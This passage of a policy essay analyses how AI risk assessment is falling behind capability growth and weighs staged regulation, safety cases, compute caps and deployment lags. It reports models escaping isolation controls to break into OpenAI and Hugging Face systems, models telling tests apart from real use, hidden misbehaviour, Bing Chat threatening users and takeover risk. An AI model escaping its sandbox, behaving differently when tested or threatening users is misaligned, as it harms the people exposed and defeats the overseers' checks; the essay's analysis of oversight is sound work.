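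*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), found too few forecasts with known outcomes to judge forecasters' accuracy. Experts who work together and look at the same data can also reach very different conclusions. Sarma and colleagues recommend planning for several plausible futures instead of relying on a single date.

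### The slowdown forecast for 2026

Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* predicted that the time horizon would start to grow more slowly that year and would again double about every seven months in 2027. Companies had made quick progress by greatly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, which was at first a small share of the total. Once it became a large share, they would no longer be able to multiply it so easily, and progress would again depend on overall computing power, which had grown three- to fourfold a year.

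The slowdown has not appeared in the forecast's first year. METR's November doubling time of 3.6 months has an interval of 2.1 to 4.9 months, which excludes seven months. It is also close to the 3.5 months that *METR Time Horizons* gave for models from 2024 and 2025, so horizons seem to have kept growing at the same fast rate. However, a trend fitted to many models would be slow to reveal a recent change, and the forecast allows until 2027 for the full slowdown.

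In the same forecast, AI would double the speed of companies' research once models had horizons of about six months, which would happen in early 2028 on the fast trend. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026, when the best models' horizons were closer to a working week. Research may therefore accelerate well before models can complete very long projects alone.

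Some evidence points to slower growth when models have to be more reliable. A commenter on the forecast noted that horizons at 80% success appeared to have returned to their earlier, slower trend after o3. Naam's figures from inside OpenAI and Google, which also use 80% success, fall short of the original *AI 2027* scenario by factors of 111 and 114. If the dangerous tasks are as messy as the work inside those companies, the models' real abilities may be growing more slowly than METR's horizons. Assessors would then have more time, but their benchmark scores would be a poorer measure of the danger.

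### Whether compute, money or weak returns will slow progress

*METR Time Horizons* argues that companies cannot keep increasing computing power at the recent rate for much longer, because doing so after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected slower growth in training compute and in the number of human researchers, leaving aside any research done by AI.

For now, AI companies' revenues are growing faster. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the first months of 2026. Growth sped up partly because Anthropic, which was growing about tenfold a year, became a larger share of the total. It is unclear whether Anthropic can keep growing that fast now that it is much larger.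 A shortage of money could well slow progress around 2030, but it is a weak reason to expect a slowdown in 2027.

Research could also yield less and less for the effort put into it. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks AI's contribution to its own improvement into three steps:

1. More capable models do more research work.
2. More research work increases the total research effort, which also depends on computing power for experiments.
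3. More research effort produces more capable models.

Progress will keep accelerating without extra computing power only if the three steps together are strong enough. Based on METR's findings, Davidson now believes step 1 is much stronger than he thought. He is less sure about step 2. Anthropic sped up even though its computing power did not grow any faster, so a shortage of computing power for experiments has not yet cancelled out the benefit of extra labour. But the shortage could become serious later. He raises his estimate for step 3 only slightly.

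Davidson concludes that runaway acceleration may or may not happen. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the details. Davidson expects that fully automating AI research would make progress two to three times as fast even without runaway acceleration. Assessors could therefore face faster progress than they do now even if weak returns prevent runaway acceleration.

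### Forecasts of assessment

In March 2026 Cotra predicted that METR might struggle to create software tasks that could measure agents' true time horizons. She was largely right. From May, METR could not give precise figures for the strongest models, though it could again once it published longer tasks in November.

In March, METR researchers ran an exercise in which they pretended to have models with 200-hour horizons. If METR's trend continues, such models would arrive around July 2027, because going from 40 hours to 200 takes 2.3 doublings, or a little over eight months from November. METR's last set of longer tasks took at least nine months to arrive, so METR may need to have started on the next set already.

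Chan's prediction is harder to judge because a benchmark might still rule out one danger after it can no longer rule out others. A fair check in mid-2027 would be to look for developers' safety arguments that still rely on a model failing a benchmark from 2026 or earlier. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years. This is consistent with Chan's forecast but doesn't establish it, because tests of dangerous abilities may last longer than tests for ranking models.

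More public money is the most obvious reason for optimism about assessment. Sarma and colleagues call for governments and philanthropists to expand independent testing, but don't predict that they will. A single increase would help only temporarily, because evaluators who keep timing people on tasks would need about ten times more money each year than the year before to keep up.

Audits could expand assessment in other ways. Illinois has passed an audit law, and six companies have promised the White House that they will hire auditors. Auditors could examine companies that METR has no time for and notice when monitoring fails, but they would not necessarily have harder tests. It is also unclear how much of this work companies will support. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between capability and safety research, which would have helped with forecasting, but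 Anthropic dropped the check midway through the study.

Experience after release may provide evidence that tests could not. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion about Opus 4.6 based on the report's evidence alone. By May it agreed that the catastrophic risk was very low, partly because nobody had publicly reported the model automating research in any key field. Incidents can also provide evidence, as when METR investigated how AI agents behaved, reasoned and worked together in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

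Relying on experience is difficult because the worst harms are rare. If incidents happen at random, three months without one is still compatible with an average of one a month, at the 95% confidence level. Such a record is very weak evidence about a catastrophe that might happen once in a decade. Developers would also have replaced the model before enough quiet months had passed.

### Three scenarios

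The gap narrows only if the length of task that evaluators can measure doubles faster than the models' time horizon. METR's January tasks gave reliable estimates up to 16 hours, and by November METR could measure horizons of about a working week. The measurable length therefore doubled every seven and a half months, or faster if the new tasks can measure more than a week. The table assumes it doubles every six months. It also assumes that today's tests stop at a quarter of the best models' horizon, a starting point invented to make the results easy to compare.

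| Scenario | Horizon doubles every | Test range doubles every | Yearly change in the gap | Gap after one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current rates continue | 3.6 months | 6 months | ×2.5 | 10-fold |
| Capability growth slows | 7 months | 6 months | ×0.8 | 3.3-fold |
| Both become twice as fast | 1.8 months | 3 months | ×6.3 | 25-fold |
| Only capabilities become twice as fast | 1.8 months | 6 months | ×25 | 100-fold |

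If capability growth slows as *METR Time Horizons* predicted, the gap would narrow but take seven years to close. The range of evaluators' tests quadruples in a year, so in a year they could measure what today's best models can do, but the best models' capabilities would have grown by a factor of 3.3. If evaluators also improved, so that their test range doubled every four months, the gap would close in about a year and a half.

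If AI speeds up assessment and AI development equally, assessment keeps pace only if test range and horizons were already growing at the same rate. When tests were already falling behind, an equal speed-up makes them fall behind faster: if both kinds of work doubled in speed, the gap would widen as much in one year as it otherwise would in two. Evaluators who are falling behind now would need to gain more from AI than developers do to keep up.

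If only capabilities speed up, tests a year from now will again reach the level of today's models, but the best models will be a hundred times beyond that level. To keep the gap from widening, evaluators would have to increase the range of their tests a hundredfold each year. They would have to stop timing people on tasks long before then.

I think the last scenario is more likely for 2027 than an equal speed-up or a slowdown, but it is at least as plausible that current rates will continue. METR's staff found no AI-designed evaluation useful in November, so there is little sign yet that AI is speeding up the hardest part of assessment. The evidence that the rate of capability growth will double again is also incomplete, since growth in METR's time horizons has not accelerated during 2026.

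### Observations that would distinguish them

The current interval for METR's estimate of the doubling time is 2.1 to 4.9 months, so a new estimate above that range would suggest a slowdown and one below it would suggest a further speed-up. The intervals are wide, so evaluators might need several new models before they could be confident.

Anthropic's scores should rise faster and faster through 2027 if its speed-up comes from AI's compounding help, but at about the present rate if nostalgebraist is right. For OpenAI, gw's explanation implies that the loss will fall more slowly once the company has used up its accumulated research.

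Evaluators could also track their own progress. Each time METR publishes new tasks, it could state the longest horizon it can measure reliably. If that limit rose from 40 to 400 hours by November 2027, it would be doubling every 3.6 months, as fast as AI models' horizons do now. If METR's own staff regularly used AI-designed evaluations, that would be an early sign that assessment was speeding up too.

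Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments should reconsider longer timelines if AI completes several-week software projects by itself or automates more than half of AI research. Either event would show that capabilities had advanced, but a government would need separate information about assessment to know whether the gap had widened. Sarma and colleagues also warn that yearly reviews will be too slow if the most powerful systems arrive in the late 2020s.

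### Cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks

A single forecast may not suit every risk, because some risks take much longer to study than others. The next table is based on the durations of existing studies and, for comparison, on the assumption that abilities in all three fields grow at the same rate as software horizons.

| Risk | Example of a study | Duration | Growth in that time, doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 1.8 months |
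|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Running existing tests | 2 weeks | 1.1-fold | 1.2-fold |
| Loss of control | METR's assessment inside Anthropic | 11 weeks | 1.6-fold | 2.6-fold |
| Biological weapons | Wet-lab trial | 8 months | 4.7-fold | 22-fold |

Cybersecurity has the best prospects for timely assessment. A computer can check whether an attack worked, and people find real software flaws often enough to provide data. In August METR's Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush used public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to look for signs of acceleration. But models already get full marks on some cybersecurity benchmarks, which therefore can't measure further improvement. Quick feedback also helps developers train models for cybersecurity, so capabilities may grow especially fast.

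Laboratory trials in biology cannot go much faster, because cells take time to grow, and assessors cannot wait for incidents to supply data. But models' biological ability may grow more slowly than the table assumes. Developers find it harder to use reinforcement learning where success takes a long time to confirm, as Newsroom America notes. For some projects, assessors can also recognise the level of ability that would be dangerous, so a good test could stay useful for years. The gap could plausibly narrow if funders paid for large trials now, before models reached that level.

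I expect the gap to widen most for loss of control. Faster AI research is part of the danger, and it also leaves assessors less time to find out whether the next model is safe. They need access to models inside companies, and recent models are increasingly able to distinguish alignment tests from capability tests. Incidents provide some evidence about how agents behave outside tests, but a capable model that hid its misbehaviour would leave fewer to study.

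## What a widening gap means for the staged approach

The case for starting with disclosure assumes that risk assessment methods will mature (premise 3) and will do so before serious harm becomes likely (premise 4). If premise 3 is false, lawmakers who promised to tighten the rules once the methods were ready would never have to act on that promise. The rules would continue to require only disclosure, even though nobody had decided that disclosure was enough.

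If premise 4 alone is false, the methods still mature, but serious harm may come first. A disaster would then probably prompt stricter rules before the science could, and lawmakers would write them in a hurry.

### How long the wait could last

Suppose lawmakers will impose strict duties as soon as evaluators can measure tasks as long as the best models can complete. At present, the models' time horizon is G times the longest task that evaluators can measure. If horizons double every D months and the measurable length doubles every E months, the wait in months is

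log₂ G / (1/E − 1/D)

This holds only when E is smaller than D. Otherwise, evaluators never catch up. The table assumes a fourfold gap and a measurable length that doubles every three months, which is much faster than METR managed in 2026.

| Horizon doubles every | Wait for strict duties | Growth in horizons during the wait |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 10.5 months | 2.8-fold |
| 5 months | 15 months | 8-fold |
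| 4 months | 2 years | 64-fold |
| 3.6 months | 3 years | About 1,000-fold |
| 3 months or less | Forever | Unlimited |

The faster models improve, the longer developers work under disclosure alone, and the more capable their models become in the meantime. If the measurable length doubled every six months, which is closer to METR's record, and models kept their current doubling time of 3.6 months, strict duties would never begin.

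This is too pessimistic about dangers like the 1,000-hour project, where a test has to reach a known level only once. For other dangers, lawmakers could still change their minds, but the argument for waiting would look as strong each year as it did the year before.

### How much evidence to wait for

In the "evidence dilemma" that Bengio and colleagues describe, waiting makes sense if it leads to better evidence. When the gap widens, new evidence is about models that developers have already replaced, and the government may understand the newest models less well than it understood those that were newest when it began waiting. That weakens the case for waiting, but it doesn't make early measures more likely to work.

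Researchers disagree about how much evidence governments should demand. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), Bommasani and 16 co-authors wrote that policymakers should adopt "highly committal" policy only for risks that meet a high standard of evidence. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that too high a standard makes governments systematically neglect some risks, because the existing evidence is biased. Companies choose what to reveal, and Microsoft, for instance, published no report on why its chatbot Bing Chat threatened users in 2023. Harms that are new or hard to study also leave less evidence than familiar ones. The space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before it exploded, and nine straight successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28% at the 95% confidence level.

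Casper and colleagues add that five of the 17 authors had undisclosed ties to industry, and that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. Both points are reasons for suspicion, but a self-interested call for evidence can still be right.

Their more useful argument is based on the difference between substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with AI, and process rules, which limit how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a required nutrition label is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules. But they argue that it is also a reason to adopt process rules immediately, because these produce evidence. They list 15, including registration of frontier models, independent risk assessments and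 incident reporting.

The two sides are closer than the argument suggests. The California report, of which Bommasani was a lead writer, counts predictions and simulations as evidence alongside observed harms, and it recommends several of the same process rules. The two sides therefore agree on the first stage, but if understanding stays limited, the reason for postponing substantive rules remains, and a government still needs another way to decide when to adopt them.

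### Setting dates

Lawmakers could keep the order of the stages and give each one a date. A law might require disclosure now, outside audits in a year and safety cases a year later. The stricter duties would then take effect unless legislators voted to delay them, whereas under California's SB 53 legislators would have to vote to introduce them. Developers would also have a reason to pay for better methods, because they would need them by a known date.

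The date may arrive before the methods are ready. Officials would then have to either ban every model or guess (premise 1), and legislators who foresaw this would probably postpone the date. They could reduce the problem by choosing second-stage duties that officials can check with existing methods, such as giving auditors access to internal records.

Fixed dates also don't adjust for the speed of progress. Over two years, horizons grow about 11-fold if they double every seven months and about 100-fold if they double every 3.6 months. A two-year deadline based on the older, seven-month rate would come about a year too late at the newer one.

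### Tying the stages to capability

If duties begin when models reach a certain capability, faster progress brings them sooner. OpenAI supports this kind of rule. Lehane (2026), who runs the company's global affairs, asks Congress for mandatory, capability-based regulation in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. Lehane also writes that OpenAI now supports some state bills it had not endorsed before, because of the recent jump in capabilities. This is a small example of advances in capability increasing support for stricter rules, even though the science of risk assessment has not matured.

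Anthropic has moved in a similar direction. It campaigned for the disclosure stage but now wants governments to go further while the science is still immature. In February, it promised concrete proposals for a "regulatory ladder" of policies that become stricter as risk increases. The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), published in June, may be its attempt to keep that promise. The framework calls for government authority to block risky models, according to *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic concedes that evaluating frontier AI is a young discipline and that it is more confident about some of its proposals than others. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published the same month, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that measures such as transparency laws "are not enough" but had felt like all that was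 possible.

A capability threshold still requires a measurement, and Anthropic found its own thresholds too ambiguous to apply with confidence. But deciding when a legal duty begins may not require a full risk assessment. If a law applied to any model more capable than a named older one, evaluators would only have to rank the two. They can often do that with an index like Epoch AI's, even when they can't say what a malicious user could do with the newer model.

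OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, proposes similar shared standards, under which developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. One of the suggested measures is perplexity, which is closely related to pretraining loss. Perplexity alone would be a poor trigger, as the comparison of GPT-4o with o3 showed, but OpenAI would also use other tests.

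Once a model reaches the threshold, however, somebody has to decide whether its safeguards are sufficient. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI's proposal specifies neither the first threshold nor the evidence a developer would need to pass it. In a commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is harsh, since a numerical threshold with an agreed test would be a real limit, but OpenAI has not yet supplied either.

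### Making developers prove safety

Dates and capability thresholds determine when a duty begins. Lawmakers also have to decide what happens when nobody can tell whether a developer has met that duty. They could put the burden of proof on the developer, so that uncertainty counts against releasing the model.

A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October shows what can happen otherwise. It would let the US Commerce Department ask a judge to block a model that posed an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage (Neely, 2026, *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*). If the department had to prove the risk, ambiguous results like those Anthropic got in biology would leave it without a case, and the power would become harder to use as the gap widened. Neely expects the bill's value to depend on details such as the burden of proof and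 the meaning of "imminent". Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the bill is much weaker than the rival FRONTIER Act and might even make dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they are today.

Premise 1 is the main objection to reversing the burden of proof. The objection is somewhat weaker if officials ask for proof of narrower claims, and OpenAI's recent practice suggests what those claims might be.

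### Safety cases before the science is ready

In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that matching the rigour of those in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. By 18 November, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required one review before a model moved from research to staff use and another before release. Academics are still working out what a safety case for frontier AI should look like, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the debate as "nascent".

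OpenAI's September guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of model misbehaviour. People can test many claims about these subjects without knowing everything a model can do. For example, OpenAI says a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. An auditor with access could check this by timing a halt.

Developers can also learn from claims that turn out to be false, so practice can come before mature science and help create it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that, during cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards, the company's models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of its research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. Any safety case that relied on those controls would have been wrong, but whoever wrote the next one would know which weaknesses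 to check for.

It works much less well for claims that events rarely test. If a developer argues that its model would not resist oversight outside a test, a year without visible trouble supports that claim only weakly. Authors who never find out whether they were right may learn mainly what reviewers accept, and those reviewers may be their colleagues. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, an internal group recommends safeguards and the company's leaders can reject its advice, though a board committee oversees their decisions.

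A regulator could improve on this by requiring every safety case to include predictions that later evidence could refute, such as how often monitors will miss a planted attack. Developers still could not prove that a model was safe in general, but officials would learn whose predictions to trust and could reject a case whose testable claims had failed.

### Starting with the risks that tests can measure

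Lawmakers could move risks to the next stage at different times, beginning with cybersecurity, where tests give quick and fairly clear results. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that its model Astra might have reached the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Two weeks later, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model had reached it. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for such a model during development as well as at release. By contrast, Anthropic's wet-lab trial in biology took far longer and still left the company unsure.

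OpenAI's tests, however, found that Astra had the ability. If Astra had failed them, OpenAI might still not have been able to rule the ability out. A cybersecurity rule would therefore work best if it required safeguards once a model showed a dangerous ability, but didn't treat a model's failure on a test as proof that it was safe.

A more serious worry is that lawmakers would prioritize the risks that are easiest to measure, when the worst may be among the hardest. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* lists biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research, and warns that the last could amplify the other three. If rules for automated research stayed at the disclosure stage because nobody could measure its risk well, that research could speed up the other dangers while regulators were still working on the first of them. Lawmakers can avoid this by using different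 triggers for different risks. For example, they might tie cybersecurity duties to test results and have duties for automated research take effect on a fixed date. Officials would also learn from cybersecurity cases, but that experience may not help much with risks where they rarely find out whether a decision was right.

### Slowing development

Governments or companies could slow development until assessment catches up, for example by limiting computing power or requiring delays, instead of adapting the rules to the gap. With a fourfold gap and a measurable length that doubles every six months, horizons would have to double every six months rather than every 3.6 just to keep the gap from widening. Closing it in two years would require a doubling time of 12 months, and closing it in one year would require horizons not to grow at all.

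Extra time helps only if evaluators know how to use it. They could finish laboratory trials and build longer tasks, but they have no accepted method for finding out how a model behaves when it doesn't recognise a test, and even a long pause might not settle that question. Karnofsky's doubt also applies, since some evidence may not exist until dangerous systems do. A company that slows down alone can also lose its lead to a less careful rival. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic now considers some of its old commitments sensible only if other companies match them.

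These objections apply more strongly to waiting for certainty than to waiting for particular studies. An eight-month trial that shows whether novices can make a virus with a model's help may well be worth waiting for, even if other questions remain. Shared rules would reduce the competitive problem, and both companies now support some form of them. Lehane wants governments to set common safety bars for when development should slow or stop, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for legislation. OpenAI has also shown that a leading developer can stop temporarily, by pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October to work on safety and security. But that pause lasted only 11 days and was for repairs the company had chosen itself, so it is weak evidence that OpenAI would wait eight months for somebody else's results.

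### Accepting disclosure for good

Lawmakers might instead conclude that relying on disclosure indefinitely is the least bad option. Strict duties may do more harm than good if nobody can apply them well, while disclosure is comparatively cheap and can change how companies behave. Casper and colleagues explain that lawyers often warn companies against writing down dangers, because an opponent could use the documents in court. If the law requires the documents anyway, companies can't protect themselves this way. A court could also compare one developer's precautions with those of its competitors without knowing how dangerous any model was in absolute terms. In February 2025, none of the seven jurisdictions that Casper and colleagues surveyed gave courts this power.

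However, courts usually act after the harm, and no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions. If all developers miss the same risk, comparing them with each other would excuse them all. Disclosure laws may also require little of the leading companies. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a framework explaining how it met the requirements in California and the EU, and it described some of its internal practices as going beyond current law.

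Defenders of lasting disclosure can reply that an ineffective safety test would prevent no more deaths than a published document, and could give the public false confidence. This is a fair objection to strict duties that depend on measuring risk, but a much weaker one to limits on computing power or required delays, which officials can enforce without knowing how dangerous a model is.

### Two regulators with the same evidence

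Imagine two regulators, A and B, who have the power to block a model and see the same test results. Both start with a 10% estimate that the model is dangerous. A thinks that releasing a dangerous model is 99 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, and B thinks it is four times as bad. Each of them blocks the model if

p × (harm of releasing a dangerous model) > (1 − p) × (harm of blocking a harmless one)

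where p is the chance that the model is dangerous. A therefore blocks any model with a chance above 1%, and B any model with a chance above 20%. The table shows what they do with the three invented tests from the discussion of ruling out dangers. A pass means that the model completed the test tasks, which is a sign of danger.

| Test | Model fails | Model passes |
|---|---|---|
| Well-made test at full strength | 0.6%: both release | 51%: both block |
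| Same test, model below full strength | 4.7%: A blocks, B releases | 40%: both block |
| Easy test | 1.1%: A blocks, B releases | 11%: A blocks, B releases |

A and B agree about every model when they use the well-made test, despite their different fears. With the easy test they never agree, because A blocks every model and B releases every model, whatever the result. These are the two bad outcomes in premise 1.

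As tests fall further behind, more decisions will resemble those in the bottom row. Regulators A and B can't settle them by discussing the evidence, because they already agree about it. A legislature would have to decide how much worse one error is than the other, and it could set the burden of proof accordingly. If it waits for the science, it leaves the decision to developers, who could release a model even when both regulators would have blocked it.

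## Limiting inputs and speed instead of measured risk

Regulators A and B disagree about which models to block, but they could still agree on how many chips a developer is using and how long ago a model finished training. Rules that limit computing power or require a delay need only facts like these. They are a form of pacing, which means deliberately delaying when developers reach a given level of capability. They give everyone more time to prepare for a model, though they don't make the model itself safer.

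### The open letter

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance too fast for people to understand or control the resulting systems. Society may need to buy time, but every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, so the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development.

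They included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI. In the post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Mowshowitz counts 1,224 signatures and reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

The signatories wanted the means to slow down if it ever becomes necessary, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). That probably made it easier for employees of competing companies to sign. Some of those companies' leaders have gone further. After the hack of Hugging Face, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that developers might have to pace AI so that society has time to strengthen its defences (Axios, 2026, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*). In September, Amodei (2026)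 wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that risk prevention can keep up.

### Why not wait for a verdict on each model

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) distinguishes conditional from unconditional pacing. Under conditional pacing, a company slows down only in response to a trigger, such as a bad risk assessment. Under unconditional pacing, the same limit applies at all times. For example, a company might never be allowed to use more than 10% of its computing power for AI research.

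Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues for limits that don't depend on judging each model. Westover claims that nobody knows, even in theory, how to argue convincingly that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, so safety cases will rest on loose judgement. Auditors under commercial pressure are then likely, in Westover's view, to approve dangerous models. Anthropic's difficulty in applying its own thresholds supports the claim about safety cases, but the claim about auditors is still a prediction because they have barely started work.

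Westover also argues that even a perfect test of whether using a model would cause harm would not be enough. Someone could steal the model, or the methods for making it, before the company used it. A company that waits until it is close to the danger may also be unable to stop in time. If this is right, there is a reason to limit inputs even after risk assessment matures.

To adopt unconditional limits, lawmakers must still judge that developing AI at full speed is too dangerous. Westover thinks incidents such as the hack of Hugging Face already show that it is. Lawmakers may find it easier to judge this once than to judge every model separately, but the limits would then delay harmless models as much as dangerous ones.

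### From computing logs to a cap

The most detailed plan for a compute cap, a limit on the computing power that a developer may spend on a stated purpose, comes from the AI Futures Project. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), it has four steps before any cap applies:

1. The company logs every job it runs on its chips. An entry includes the chip-hours, the type of chip, who ran the job, and the code and data for research jobs. If an AI agent started the job, the log identifies the agent.
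2. The company converts different chips into a common unit and sorts the jobs, using both AI and people. Any work that improves capabilities counts as capability research, even if it also improves safety. The company estimates separately how much of its computing power was idle.
3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimated error rate. It also describes a random sample of, say, 30 projects that it did not count as capability research.
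4. An outside auditor verifies what it published.

Dean and Larsen call these reports verified compute allocation disclosures. A company could begin by putting them in the safety framework that SB 53 requires, but Dean and Larsen want the disclosures to move soon to a channel with real liability, such as financial reporting. They hope chief executives and boards will then check the figures carefully for their own protection.

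The random sample is a safeguard that takes little work. If a tenth of the supposedly harmless computing were really capability research, 30 projects sampled in proportion to their computing would include at least one such project 96% of the time. If the share were a fiftieth, the chance would be 45%. Readers would also have to recognise the project as capability research from the company's own description.

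Once there are reliable totals, a company or a government can limit the share that goes to capability research. Dean and Larsen give an invented example of a company before and after such a change:

| Use of computing power | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Customers' use that later feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other use by customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that detect misuse | 4% | 11% |
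| Safety and other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The combined share of the first two rows falls from 66% to 20%. Most of the freed computing power goes to customers, so the company could earn more in the short term while advancing more slowly.

Auditing computing power is a more modest task than auditing safety. Cotra worries that it is too early to talk of verifying and auditing the risk of losing control of AI, because companies don't make structured claims about that risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. A figure for how much computing power went to research is such a claim, but auditors can still get it wrong, since a company might mislabel its research or use chips they don't know about. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method is not robust enough against a company under strong pressure to cheat, but they think auditors could limit the error to about 6%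 with further measures.

If that means 6% of a company's total computing power, a company that reports using 15% might really be using 21%. Auditors could still easily tell it from one that uses 66%, but they could not enforce a very tight cap. An earlier plan, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), would require companies to devote, for example, at least 70% of their computing power to customers and 25% to safety research, leaving at most 5% for capability research, which is less than the possible error.

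### How much time a cap buys

In a blog post of the same title, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. An intelligence explosion is a period of very rapid progress driven by AI doing AI research.

A crude calculation gives a similar figure. Cutting research from 66% to 15% of a company's computing power reduces research computing by a factor of 4.4. If the company's total computing power grows three- to fourfold a year, research computing returns to its earlier level after about 13 to 16 months. It then grows as fast as it did before the cap, but stays more than a year behind where it would have been.

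A cap on the share therefore delays progress without permanently reducing its growth rate. A cap on the absolute amount would do more. Westover suggests, among other options, holding research to 10% of the computing power a company had at the end of 2026. If the company's total then tripled in a year, research would fall to about 3% of it. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the time horizon's growth rate as proportional to that of computing power, so halving the growth rate of computing power would halve that of the time horizon. The model excludes the possibility that better software alone could cause runaway progress, which is what worries many supporters of pacing.

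If the longest task evaluators can measure doubles every six months, a year's delay would let them measure tasks four times as long by the time models reach any given level. That would close the fourfold gap assumed in the last section's examples. But if models' horizons then went back to doubling every 3.6 months, the gap would return in about 18 months. Larsen and Dean think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to put a more durable policy in place.

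### Lags and freezes

Governments could instead limit which models a company uses for AI research. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (Lifland and Dean, 2026) defines two versions of this limit. Under a three-month deployment lag, a company may do AI research only with models at least three months old, or with newer ones that are no more capable than those. Under a freeze, it may not use any model above a chosen capability level for AI research. A freeze requires someone to measure capability, but only well enough to rank models.

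A lag can cover internal use only, or public release as well. If it covers only internal use, customers could use a new model before the company's own researchers could. The public would see what the newest models can do, and outside researchers could use them for safety work. These are two of the benefits that *Beware delaying public deployment* attributes to early release. But auditors would have to make sure the company did not do its research through the public product. Lifland therefore argues that lags need verified records of computing power almost as much as caps do.

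The proposed lengths vary widely. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues suggest nine months, and Westover suggests six as a stopgap. For significantly more capable models, Amodei proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. Anthropic is trying out 14 days. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates the effects of these shorter measures. The table adds Larsen and Dean's figure for the cap.

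| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60–90-day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
| 14-day waiting period | The same two milestones | 2 and 4 weeks |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 15% compute cap | Intelligence explosion | About a year |

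The estimates are very uncertain, and they all come from a group that wants AI development to slow down. They assume that companies apply the waiting periods to small improvements as well as large ones, either from January 2027 or throughout the period of rapid progress. Even so, the difference between the two kinds of delay of six weeks or more is informative. When a company postpones a training run but continues its research, it saves up better methods, which Lifland calls a software overhang, and uses them when training starts. A waiting period slows the research itself, because researchers have to work with older models.

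For the same reason, a lag does little while AI contributes little to research, or while a new model is hardly better at research than the old one. The lag's effect grows as companies rely more on their models. A cap works immediately, because experiments already need computing power. Lifland and Dean consider caps about as good as lags and freezes, or slightly better, and would ideally combine them. They think the options are close enough in value that supporters should push for whichever is most feasible.

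Only the lag provides time to test a new model before a company uses it, because a company under a cap could put the model to work on the day it finished training.

### A three-month lag for Claude Mythos

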